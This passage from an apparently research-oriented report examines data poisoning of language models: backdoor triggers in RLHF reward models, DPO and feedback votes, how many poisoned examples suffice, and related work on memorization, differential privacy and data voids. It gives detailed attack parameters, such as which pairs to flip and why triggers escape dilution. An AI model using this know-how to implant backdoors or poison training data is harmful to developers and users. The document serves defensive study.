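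Real training makes this harder because the reward model can only reinforce answers that the chatbot writes. If 2,000 training prompts contain the trigger and the chatbot answers each one once, a behaviour with a one in 10,000 chance per answer will probably never appear. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a rater could completely reverse the reward model's preferences without changing the chatbot.

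### A reversed reward model and an unchanged chatbot

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested the two steps one after the other. They used Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and a public Anthropic dataset in which raters had picked the less harmful of two answers. To imitate a malicious rater, they added a trigger to randomly chosen prompts and swapped the labels, so that the more harmful answer was marked as the better one. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), who later used the same dataset in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, report that it holds 42,537 comparisons.

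The table shows how often the reward model still preferred the safer answer when the trigger was present. Some of the counts are the share multiplied by the dataset size.

| Comparisons flipped | Share | Accuracy with trigger, 7 billion | Accuracy with trigger, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 212 | 0.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| about 425 | 1% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| about 1,280 | 3% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
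| about 1,700 | 4% | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| about 2,130 | 5% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 4,253 | 10% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed between 74% and 77% at every poisoned share.

A clean reward model agrees with the human labels about 74% of the time, so one that exactly reversed its judgements would agree about 26% of the time. With 5% of the data poisoned, both models scored close to 26%. With only 212 flipped comparisons, the smaller model's score fell about two thirds of the way from 74% to 26%.

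The researchers then used the reward model to train chatbots on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They compared the chatbots' answers to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. A separate reward model, trained only on clean data, scored the answers for harm. The chatbots began to give harmful answers to prompts with the trigger when about 5% of the feedback was poisoned, and the effect was stronger at 10%. Without the trigger, they remained as harmless as before.

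At 4% the reward model was almost as thoroughly reversed as at 5%, yet the chatbot did not change. The second step therefore probably limited the attack. However, the reward model also became more confident in its wrong judgements as the poisoned share grew, which accuracy does not measure.

Reinforcement learning blocked small amounts of poison. When there was enough poison for the attack to succeed, it also worked on harmful requests about subjects that the poisoned comparisons had not covered. Training on the same poisoned data as demonstrations alone did not spread the behaviour in this way.

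A narrower attack needed less poison. When the researchers flipped only comparisons about murder, and chose the most harmful of those, a 3% share was enough to change the chatbot's answers on that topic. The effect on other topics was limited. The smaller amount of poison is roughly what local share would predict, but choosing the most harmful examples may also have reduced the amount needed.

The two sizes of chatbot became vulnerable at about the same share of poisoned feedback. This is limited evidence about the effect of model size, since the larger chatbot has less than twice as many parameters as the smaller one and both were trained with the same 7-billion-parameter reward models.

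### Does the share matter more than the count?

Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share of poisoned prompts matters more than the absolute number the model sees. They based this on a run with two passes of reinforcement learning over data that was 3% poisoned, which produced a weaker backdoor than a single pass at 5%.

The two-pass run trained the model on prompts with the trigger about 2,550 times, against about 2,130 times in the single pass at 5%. If only this count mattered, the two-pass run should have produced the stronger backdoor. But it had only about 1,280 different flipped comparisons, fewer than the 5% run, so a theory based on the number of different poisoned examples would also predict a weaker effect.

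The reward models also differed, scoring 38.2% with the trigger when trained at 3% poisoning and 28.2% at 5%, so the two-pass run was trained on a less thoroughly reversed signal. The second pass could not correct this because it repeated only the reinforcement learning.

With 3% of the data poisoned, the attack failed after one pass but worked after a second pass at the same share. This is evidence that share alone does not explain whether the attack works.

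Every run used 42,537 comparisons, so the number of flipped comparisons and their share of the data always rose together. We can't tell from this experiment which one matters. Finding out would require runs that combine the same 2,130 flipped comparisons with several different amounts of clean data.

### Poisoned demonstrations and poisoned ratings together

Rando and Tramèr also included the poisoned examples in the demonstrations used before reinforcement learning. They did this for simplicity and said the attack works without it, but later results give some reason to doubt that claim.

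Sanderson, Wang and colleagues poisoned the post-training stages separately in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026). They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models on 24,500 demonstrations, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 demonstrations, made the model comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger.

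Clean preference training, with either PPO or direct preference optimisation, then reduced that success rate to nearly zero. The clean comparisons did not contain the trigger, but they trained the model to avoid harmful answers like those the backdoor produced. This matches the pretraining results, in which the harmful compliance backdoor was the least likely to survive.

Poisoning only the reward model's data also failed with PPO, even when the researchers flipped 5% of the comparisons. Poisoning both the demonstrations and the comparisons worked. Judging by the odds formula, this is probably because poisoned demonstrations make harmful answers common enough for PPO to sample and reinforce them using the poisoned reward model. If so, clean preference training had only suppressed the backdoor, and part of the 5% result from 2023 may have come from the poisoned demonstrations. The two studies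 used different models and triggers, so the comparison is not exact.

Two contributions at different stages can each look harmless but together change the model. Limiting each contributor's share separately at each stage may therefore not protect the whole process, even if each limit worked when tested on its own stage.

### Training directly on comparisons

Direct preference optimisation has no reward model, and the harmful answer is already in the data, so the main model does not have to come up with it. We should expect poisoned ratings to work more easily than with PPO because this largely removes the second step.

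Sanderson and colleagues achieved a 100% attack success rate on the smallest Qwen model by flipping 2% of the pairs, without poisoning any demonstrations. That is about 850 pairs if they trained on the whole dataset. When they also poisoned 0.5% of the refusal demonstrations, only 22 or 23 examples, flipping 1% of the pairs was nearly as effective.

They also compared two ways of allocating what they call a fixed budget of poison. One run poisoned 0.5% of the demonstrations and 1% of the pairs, and the other poisoned 1.5% of the pairs alone. The split run reached a high success rate faster. Because the two datasets differ in size, it also used fewer poisoned examples on the same assumption, about 450 in total compared with about 640 in the other run.

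Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the choice of pairs mattered as much as their number. They trained LLaMA-2 7B on the same Anthropic data and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of its answers from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, flipping 0.5% of the pairs gave a rating of 2.26 when the researchers chose the pairs at random and 3.42 when they chose those that a clean model had ranked most confidently. Random selection needed about eight times as many pairs, 4% of the data, to reach a similar rating of 3.43.

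This selection method requires access to a model trained on the clean data, which an ordinary rater would not have. The most influential pairs also differed between models, and those for LLaMA-2 hardly overlapped with those for two other models. When 0.1% of the pairs (about 43) were flipped, flipping the selected pairs worked no better than flipping random ones.

Without a trigger, the attack was far harder. Flipping a selected 25% of the pairs had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%. The formula ln(c/k) predicts this kind of difficulty, because honest comparisons of similar answers directly oppose the false ones. Clean feedback therefore does dilute poison that has no trigger.

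### PoisonBench

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models with direct preference optimisation. In one attack, when a prompt contained the trigger, the preferred answer mentioned a particular company, politician or political topic. In the other, the trigger lowered one quality of the answers, such as helpfulness.

They varied the poisoned share in the first attack from 0.01% to 5% and reported a log-linear relation between the share and the frequency of the implanted mention. For mentions of Tesla by Llama-3-8B, their formula is

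ln f = 143.37 × r − 7.41

where f is the frequency of the mention and r is the share. It gives a frequency of 0.06% without poison, 0.07% at a 0.1% share, 0.25% at 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%.

Under this formula, small shares of poisoned data barely change the frequency, and almost all of the increase comes above 3%. This is closer to the opposite of Fu and colleagues' conclusion that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model's behaviour substantially. The formulas also can't hold over the whole range, since the one for Qwen-1.5-14B predicts a frequency of 140% at a 5% share.

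The dataset was the same size throughout, so r could stand for the share of poisoned pairs or, multiplied by a constant, their number. The good fit doesn't favour either interpretation.

Other factors had very large effects at a fixed dose. With 3% of the pairs poisoned, the average increase in mentions ranged from less than one percentage point in one model to 82 points in another. Llama-3-8B's mentions of Tesla rose by 5.6 points when the trigger was a common short question and by 93.6 points when it was a phrase unrelated to the conversation. This fits the idea that a trigger works best where clean data varies least.

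Model size did not have a consistent effect. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average increase was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In the Yi-1.5 family, the larger of two models was slightly more resistant.

The attack also affected inputs that the poisoned pairs had not included. In one experiment the trigger was a statement of the current year. Clean pairs were labelled 2022 or 2023, and poisoned pairs 2024 or 2025. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score fell from about 63 to about 27 for the poisoned years, and it was also low for 2026 (28) and 2027 (32). The model had learned to distinguish earlier years from later ones, not just to recognise the two poisoned labels, so the poisoner influenced its responses for years on which they had contributed no data.

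Changing the training method helped only a little. Of five methods that learn from pairs, the most resistant reduced the average effect of the second attack from 30 points to 23. A method designed to tolerate wrong labels reduced it by about one point. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, an attack that poisoned 10% of the pairs carried over only partly to the models' own answers, so a high share does not guarantee a strong effect.

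### Votes from a single user

Chatbot users can often give an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) examines whether one user could exploit this feedback with no access to the training data beyond their own prompts and votes.

A vote can only reinforce an answer the model has already given. To get around this, the simulated attacker asked the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvoted the false one when it appeared. The researchers mixed these votes with ordinary feedback and used them to train Zephyr-7B, an open model, with KTO, a method that learns from individual upvotes and downvotes rather than pairs of answers and has no separate reward model.

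One false claim was that an invented animal called a wag lives in Africa. Of the 2,000 training items, 200 were poisoned. Before training, the model chose the false claim on 5% of two-option questions. Afterwards it did so on 51%, or 65% if the attacker's prompt had also included the question. General benchmark scores hardly changed.

As of October 2026, Hillel and colleagues seem to have run the only feedback experiment that varies the amount of ordinary feedback separately from the amount of poison. It used false financial news. The unpoisoned model picked the false headline 34% of the time. This rose to 80.7% with 200 poisoned votes among 2,000 items, and to 73% with 100 poisoned votes and 10,000 clean ones.

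When the share of poisoned votes fell from 10% to about 1% and their number halved, the gain over the baseline fell only from 47 points to 39. The researchers conclude that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned votes. They suggest that the poisoned votes all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback concerns other things and does not counteract them. This matches the first explanation for the document results.

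The evidence is limited to one domain, mostly one model, and questions with two options. The model also tended to accept the headlines already (the baseline was 34%), so the result may not apply to behaviours that start near zero.

Poisoning had a much weaker effect on open-ended questions. When the model had to answer in its own words, it went back to its original knowledge about the invented animals and the financial news in every configuration up to 5,000 items with 40% poison, or 2,000 poisoned votes. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned votes among 10,000 items, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. Nobody has found a dose that works reliably on this measure, so we cannot yet study how the threshold grows.

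Insecure code was an exception. With 200 poisoned votes among 2,000 items, 60% of the model's open-ended coding answers included a setting that disables a security check. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to make it contradict what it knows. The odds formula is consistent with this, since a behaviour that starts out fairly common needs a smaller push.

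They also repeated the wag experiment with direct preference optimisation and described the effects as comparable to those of KTO. But they report 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open ones, which seems much weaker than the 51% and 65% they had obtained with KTO on the same data.

Whether a user's votes would reach a real model in this form depends on the developer. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward signal was preferences from trained annotators, because user reactions remained noisy even after heavy filtering. Meta also trained a small model to predict thumbs-up reactions and used it to help choose answers for the next round of demonstrations. Meta's data pipeline drops near-duplicate prompts, which would probably remove most of a hundred near-identical requests from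 one user. Other companies may use votes more directly.

### When a constant number could be enough

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) derived bounds on how many comparisons an attacker must add to an honest dataset to make the trained model follow a chosen policy, meaning a chosen way of answering every prompt. The bounds depend on the size of the honest dataset. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), the result shows that attackers may have to add many comparisons.

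The setting of Nika and colleagues shows where this dependence comes from. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and the answer, with weights ω, and training adds a penalty (λ/2)‖ω‖² to the loss so that the weights stay small. At the trained weights the total slope is zero. Multiplying that condition by ω gives

λ‖ω‖² = sum of x / (1 + eˣ) over all comparisons

where x is the reward model's lead for the answer that the rater marked as better. A comparison can add at most 0.28 to the right-hand side, however the attacker writes it, because x/(1 + eˣ) never exceeds that value. An honest comparison that the attacker wants to reverse has a negative x. If the attacker wants a lead of two points in the wrong direction, x is −2 and the comparison subtracts 1.76. The attacker then needs at least six false comparisons for every honest one that disagrees, so the required number grows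 in proportion to the honest data.

With a trigger, the result is different. Suppose that prompts with the trigger have features of their own, with weights ω_t. Honest comparisons do not involve those features, so they drop out of the condition for ω_t. The k false comparisons then have to satisfy only

k ≥ λ‖ω_t‖² / 0.28

which does not contain the size of the honest dataset. In this simplified reward model, a constant number of false ratings can therefore be enough for the first step. This depends on how the developer sets the penalty. If the loss is an average over the dataset and the penalty stays fixed, then λ in this formula grows with the dataset, and so does the required number.

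The calculation doesn't cover the second step, because Nika and colleagues assume that reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the learned reward. This may be why their results differ from the language-model experiments, in which direct preference optimisation has been easier to poison than reinforcement learning. They found that direct preference optimisation tends to stay closer to the starting model when the attacker's target is far away.

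The second step might depend on share because of how developers choose the prompts for reinforcement learning. If they draw a fixed number of prompts from the preference data while that data grows, the trigger appears in fewer of them as the poisoned share falls. If they draw the prompts from somewhere else, the trigger may never appear. Rando and Tramèr describe the reuse of the same prompts in both steps as a crucial assumption of their attack.

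The claim that the number of poisoned examples needed stays roughly constant as the dataset grows is much less well supported for feedback than for documents. For votes that train the model directly, one experiment supports it on two-option questions, with up to 10,000 clean items. For direct preference optimisation, a few hundred flipped pairs in a dataset of about 40,000 can implant a backdoor, but nobody seems to have checked whether the same number works in a much larger dataset. The claim is untested for a reward model followed by reinforcement learning.

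Researchers could test this fairly simply by keeping the 2,130 flipped comparisons that worked in 2023 and increasing the honest comparisons from about 40,000 to 400,000, which would cut the poisoned share from 5% to about 0.5%. They could then check whether the reward model still reverses its judgements and whether the chatbot still changes. In the original dataset, a 0.5% share was 212 flipped comparisons, which were enough to distort the reward model but far too few to change the chatbot.

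## Rare knowledge and memorization: why large influence may be unavoidable

Training a model so that a few documents can't change it also makes it harder for the model to learn anything that only a few documents mention. Poisoned documents and true documents on obscure subjects are both rare, and a training method may be unable to tell them apart. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner can be as accurate as possible only if some single examples strongly influence it.

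### Feldman's argument

The argument concerns classifiers, which assign labels to inputs, and it has three premises.

1. Data consist of many subgroups, and a lot of them are rare. Photographs of birds, for instance, show many species from many angles. Subgroup sizes often roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common item appears a tenth as often as the most common one. Many subgroups therefore appear in a dataset exactly once.
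2. A learner can't label a subgroup reliably until it has seen an example from it.
3. A learner can't tell from one example how common the subgroup is. If a subgroup appears once among n examples, it may make up about 1/n of all data, so that users will ask about it again. It may also be a freak that almost never recurs.

A learner that ignores single examples loses the useful ones along with the freaks, so the most accurate learner fits them all. Feldman defines how far a learner has memorized an example as

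P(correct on the example, after training with it) − P(correct on the example, after training without it)

This is the example's pointwise influence, measured at its own input. He then proves that

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of single examples that the learner gets wrong)

where τ is the average frequency of a subgroup that has appeared once.

A small example based on one of his shows how this works. A learner gets 1,000 training examples with yes-or-no labels. Half of all data come from 500 ordinary topics, each making up 1 in 1,000 items. The other half come from 500,000 very rare topics, each making up 1 in a million. An ordinary topic has about a 37% chance of appearing exactly once in the training set, so about 184 of them do. About 500 of the very rare topics also appear once. The learner therefore has about 684 single examples and cannot tell which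 184 come from ordinary topics and are useful.

If the learner memorizes all 684, it answers correctly on the 184 ordinary topics, which account for 18.4% of future questions. If it guesses instead, it gets half of those questions wrong, and its overall error rises from 34.2% to 43.4%. Both error rates are high because the learner has never seen most of the topics. The 500 very rare topics account for only 0.05% of future questions, so memorizing them gains almost nothing but does no harm.

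Now suppose that 10% of the single examples have false labels, through error or malice. Memorizing them all still gives the right answer on 90% of the ordinary topics among them, compared with 50% from guessing, so it lowers the error by 7.4 points instead of 9.2. Feldman proves more generally that fitting a single example is the best strategy as long as its label is more likely to be correct than any other. So if most contributors are honest, the most accurate learner will repeat a dishonest contributor's answer on any topic that nobody else covers.

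The conclusion depends on many subgroups having a frequency near 1/n. With 10,000 examples from the same topics, each ordinary topic would appear about ten times, and nearly all the examples that were alone in their topic would be outliers. Not memorizing them would raise the error by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Under Zipf's law, there is no such gap between ordinary and very rare subgroups. For 50,000 examples from 50,000 subgroups that follow this law, Feldman calculates that about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subgroup. A ten-class classifier that doesn't fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the best possible error of about 15%.

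The second premise is weaker for language models, which can infer much about an unfamiliar topic from related ones. But they cannot infer some facts this way, such as an obscure painter's birthday.

### Test images that depend on one training image

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on image classifiers in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained 2,000 to 4,000 models per dataset, each on a random 70% of the training images. They estimated a training image's influence on a test image by comparing how often models trained with and without that training image labelled the test image correctly. They counted a test image as dependent if a memorized training image of the same class raised that rate by at least 15 percentage points.

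| Dataset | Dependent test images | Share of the test set | Dependent on exactly one training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

One image is 0.002% of CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images, so an effect of 15 percentage points is 7,500 times the image's share of the data. Most test images do not depend this strongly on any single training image, which is consistent with a small average influence.

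Feldman and Zhang also retrained their CIFAR-100 model without the influential training images (at most 1,015). Accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 dependent images it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss.

Some of this influence comes from flaws in the datasets. When one training image raised accuracy on a test image by more than 40 percentage points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together. But more than 80% of the influences were smaller than that, and most of those pairs showed similar subjects from different sources. The estimates may also be somewhat high, because each model was trained without 30% of the images and so often lacked other images it could have learned the same thing from.

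### How many repetitions a fact needs

Language models usually need to see a fact more than once. For *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), Gaber, Dolev and colleagues invented 2,048 facts about fictional things, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. They wrote documents paraphrasing each fact and mixed 0 to 1,000 of them per fact into the pretraining data of models with 360 million and 7 billion parameters. With no documents about a fact, the models answered multiple-choice questions about it at around chance level. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of documents.

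Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, found a similarly gradual rise for real facts. They trained eight models of 172 to 432 million parameters on Wikipedia and estimated how often each fact appeared by counting the sentences that named both of the things it connects. For their best model, the fitted chance of a correct answer about a fact that appeared x times is

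1 − 0.88 / (1 + x)^0.12

This gives 12% for a fact that never appeared, 34% for one that appeared ten times, 49% for 100 times and 62% for 1,000. The percentage rises gradually, with no threshold at which the model learns a fact.

Models can memorize exact strings after fewer repetitions. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, put email addresses and phone numbers into fine-tuning data between one and 50 times each. They prompted four models with the text that had preceded each item and checked whether the models reproduced the item. Two models reproduced at least half of the items that had appeared ten times. A third needed 50 repetitions to reach half, and the fourth didn't reach half even at 50.

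Individual facts vary a lot around these averages. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models learned some facts that appeared at most ten times and forgot some that appeared more than 1,000 times. Larger models also seem to need fewer repetitions. Christoph and colleagues found that their larger models did better on rare facts but not consistently on common ones. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), two models with 6 and 7 billion parameters needed to see facts far less often than a 1-billion-parameter model did to represent them in a simple, regular way.

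Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents, which is within the range of document counts from which models learn ordinary facts. If a developer wants a model to learn facts that appear in 100 or 250 documents, the training method must let some groups of documents that small influence the model.

One result suggests that obscure topics are slightly harder for a contributor to influence. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models that continued pretraining on new documents learned little about people and places that had rarely appeared in their original data. A contributor who writes about an obscure topic supplies a large share of the documents about it, but may need more documents before the model learns anything.

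### A guarantee for every single item

Differential privacy is a guarantee about a training method that limits the pointwise influence of every item. Take two datasets that differ in one item. For any set S of possible trained models, the guarantee is

P(the model is in S, with the item) ≤ e^ε × P(the model is in S, without the item) + δ

The same holds with the two datasets swapped. The number ε limits how much one item can affect the trained model, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. Because S can be any set of models, including all those that give a particular answer to a particular question, the guarantee covers every answer to every input. Developers usually achieve it by capping each example's effect on an update and then adding random noise to mask the remaining effect.

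With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. Ignoring δ, an answer that has a one in a million chance without the item has at most a 7.4 in a million chance with it. An answer that is already plausible could change much more, for example from 12% to 88%.

The limit weakens very quickly as the group of items grows. Each additional item can multiply the probability by another 7.4, so the guarantee for k items has kε in place of ε. The table shows how far this would allow the probability of an answer to rise from one in a million.

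| Items from one contributor | ε for the group | Highest probability the guarantee permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0007% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 10 | 2.2% |
| 6 | 12 | 16% |
| 7 | 14 | 100% |
| 250 | 500 | 100% |

For 250 items the multiplier is e^500, a number with 218 digits, so the guarantee rules nothing out. To guarantee an ε of 2 for a group of 250, a developer would need an ε of 0.008 for each item, which takes far more noise. These figures come from a general rule, and a calculation for a specific training method can give a somewhat better limit.

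### What the guarantee costs

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens.

The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens at a time (the privacy unit) and treats copies of a sequence as separate items. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, although for most sources it was fewer than three. An attacker's 250 documents of 1,680 tokens each would spread over about 500 sequences. At this δ, once a group reaches 13 sequences, the general rule no longer limits how much the group can change the probability of any answer, because the allowance for exceptions also grows with the group.

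Sinha and McKenna (2025), who announced the model for Google, explain that, as a result, VaultGemma essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that occurs in many. They also say that VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The table gives some of the scores, in percent, that Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues report.

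| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| SIQA (social common sense) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |

The gap to Gemma 3 is largest on general knowledge and smallest on social common sense. Feldman's argument predicts this, because general knowledge depends on rare facts, while common sense depends on patterns that recur throughout the data. However, Gemma 3 has a newer design and training recipe, so differential privacy may not explain the whole gap.

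In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) compared VaultGemma with several ordinary models, including Gemma 2, which has about twice as many parameters but was trained on the same mixture of data. They asked each model to write encyclopedia articles and used a program to check the claims against the real Wikipedia articles. On science topics, the program accepted an average of 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.3% of Gemma 2's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training ended before those articles existed. VaultGemma made false claims in place of the facts it had failed to learn.

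They also measured how differential privacy changes the number of repetitions a fact needs. They trained the smallest GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes. Without differential privacy, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With an ε of 30, facts had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. With an ε of 13 or less, the model learned nothing even at 60 times per pass. The test used only five facts at each frequency and a small dataset. Noise does less damage when there is more data, so these numbers would not apply directly to a model like VaultGemma.

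In practice, differential privacy can protect against larger groups than the mathematics guarantees. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned their four models with an ε of 5, they couldn't extract a single address or phone number, even those that appeared 50 times. The general rule gives a group of 50 an ε of 250, which would permit any outcome. One of the four, VaultGemma, had resisted extraction best when they fine-tuned the models without privacy. They tested for leaked secrets, so the results don't show whether the same training would stop an attacker from implanting a backdoor with 250 documents.

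### Ways to reduce the conflict

Most facts worth knowing are stated by several people in different words. A training method could therefore discount whatever only one contributor claims and still learn most of them. Gaber and colleagues' results support this up to a point, since their models learned facts from paraphrases. But repetition in another language hardly helped. In the smaller model, an Arabic document about a fact improved answers in English only about 1% as much as an English document did. A model trained this way would also miss true facts that have only one source. The developer would also have to know which documents come from different people, a problem for any cap on sources.

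A model can also look facts up instead of storing them. A developer could train it with strict limits on each contributor's influence and let it search for rare information when a user asks. If only one page covers a topic, the answer still depends on that page, but the user can see which page it was, and the developer can remove a bad page without retraining the model.

A more promising approach is to limit influence on behaviour but not on facts. Thousands of demonstrations teach a model how to decline harmful requests, so this knowledge is not rare, and by Feldman's reasoning a developer loses little by ignoring any one demonstration. The developer could pretrain the model in the ordinary way and use differential privacy only in fine-tuning. When Ramesh and colleagues did this with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, an ε of 8 kept it from learning much about new AI products. The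 program accepted 31.6% of the model's claims about these products, compared with 32.9% before fine-tuning and 37.7% after fine-tuning without differential privacy. The model's knowledge from pretraining did not change significantly.

Developers can also identify the people who supply fine-tuning data. Sinha and McKenna say it is better to make the user the privacy unit where data map clearly to users. A developer could do the same with contractors, so that one contractor's 100 demonstrations would count as a single item. This works best with many contractors. If 50 people wrote 5,000 demonstrations, enough noise to hide any one person's contribution would probably hide much of what the other 49 had taught.

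Private fine-tuning does not undo behaviour that a model learned in pretraining. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues make the same point about private information. Hu and colleagues implanted hidden commands through pretraining, and the commands survived clean post-training in their largest model. Facts and behaviour are also hard to separate. Graf and colleagues' models came to favour one aircraft maker over another because of the text about both in their training data. A chatbot that recommended that maker's planes would be relying on what look like facts.

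## Data voids: how a few sources come to control a topic

A data void is a topic or query on which little material exists, so a few sources can dominate it. Search engines faced this problem before chatbots did. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) contrasts searches for "basketball", which match an almost endless supply of pages, with searches that match almost nothing.

Golebiewski and boyd give the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. In early 2018, Google and Bing both reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page was mostly weather, property and directory pages that companies generate automatically for every town. Hardly anyone searched for the name. Golebiewski and boyd judged that someone could get a new website onto that first page fairly easily, and fewer than 3% of Bing searches go past the first page.

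Golebiewski and boyd distinguish five types of void in the 2019 edition. The table also shows why other people's pages offer so little competition in each.

| Type | How it arises | Why there is little competition |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | Many people suddenly search for an obscure name | Journalists have not written their articles yet |
| Strategic new terms | Manipulators coin a phrase and publish under it | Nobody else uses the phrase |
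| Outdated terms | People still search for a word that most writers have dropped | Older pages remain, but search engines prefer newer ones |
| Fragmented concepts | Two wordings for one subject lead to different pages | Other people's pages use the other wording |
| Problematic queries | The question itself is offensive or conspiratorial | Few reputable pages address it in those words |

Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town, became a breaking-news data void in November 2017, when a gunman attacked a church there. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit had linked the town and the gunman to Antifa, the left-wing protest movement, and their posts reached the first page of search results. Newsweek then attributed the claim to far-right media in a headline, but search engines cut the headline short, so users saw only the part that blamed Antifa.

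In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, boyd recalls that search engines at the time never notified users when the engine had too little reliable material, because designers built them to return something.

### The same arithmetic without a trigger

In every type of void, a source has influence because few others cover the topic, so its share of the text on that topic is high. That share falls as other people write about the topic, even if the source does nothing differently.

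Manipulators who have just coined a phrase have a local share of 100% for it, as an attacker does for a backdoor's trigger. Unlike a trigger, the phrase involves no hidden behaviour, and ordinary users type it themselves. Some come across it by accident, and others search for it because someone on talk radio or in an online group told them to.

A data void can also exist within a popular subject. Suppose 10,000 pages discuss a subject, but only 50 use a certain wording. Someone who adds 50 pages with that wording has written about 0.5% of the pages on the subject, but half of the pages that use the wording. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that his radicalisation began when he searched for "black on white crime". Race and crime are widely discussed, but hardly anyone outside white supremacist groups made websites that used that phrase.

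### Scots Wikipedia

Contributors can fill a void badly without meaning any harm. Scots is a close relative of English spoken in Lowland Scotland, and according to ArtsJournal, its edition of Wikipedia is one of the largest free collections of Scots online. In August 2020, a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who could not speak Scots had written much of that edition. He made over 100,000 edits between 2013 and 2020, Verdict reports, apparently in good faith. He translated word by word, sometimes incorrectly, so the pages had English grammar with Scots words scattered through them.

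ArtsJournal puts his share at 49% of all entries, while The Spectator's *Scots* (2020) puts it at "a fifth or even a half" of 60,000. Other counts put his total at 20,000 to 23,000 articles, which would be a third of the encyclopaedia or slightly more. Volunteers later deleted most of his articles.

Even if those articles averaged 1,000 tokens, 23,000 of them would total 23 million tokens, or about one in 650,000 of the tokens that Llama 3 trained on. But they could be a large fraction of the texts in Scots. A commenter in the discussion thread *The problem is that this person cannot speak Scots* (2020) noted that the language-technology developer Robyn Speer had warned at the time that the articles might be a multilingual model's entire training data for Scots.

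That was a warning, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on a model. Measuring it would be difficult because a model trained mostly on English would probably write Scots with English grammar even if the teenager had never edited a page. Researchers would have to train two models, one with his articles and one without, and ask Scots speakers to judge the Scots each one writes.

The articles affected human readers more directly. The Scots Language Centre's *The Big Wiki Rewrite* (2020) notes that anyone who had searched online in Scots had almost certainly landed on a Wikipedia page.

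### Training and retrieval

A data void can affect a chatbot's answers through training or retrieval. In training, the model learns from the few documents on a topic, and what it learns stays in its parameters. In retrieval, the chatbot queries a search engine while it is answering and bases its answer on some of the pages returned, but the model's parameters do not change.

When a chatbot searches the web, a source's local share is its share of the pages retrieved. If a search returns eight pages and one source wrote six of them, that source's local share is 75%, however many other pages the web contains. A page can start to influence answers as soon as a search engine lists it, and can stop when it disappears or better pages outrank it. Text learned in training affects answers even when the chatbot does not search, and the effect normally lasts until the developer trains the model again.

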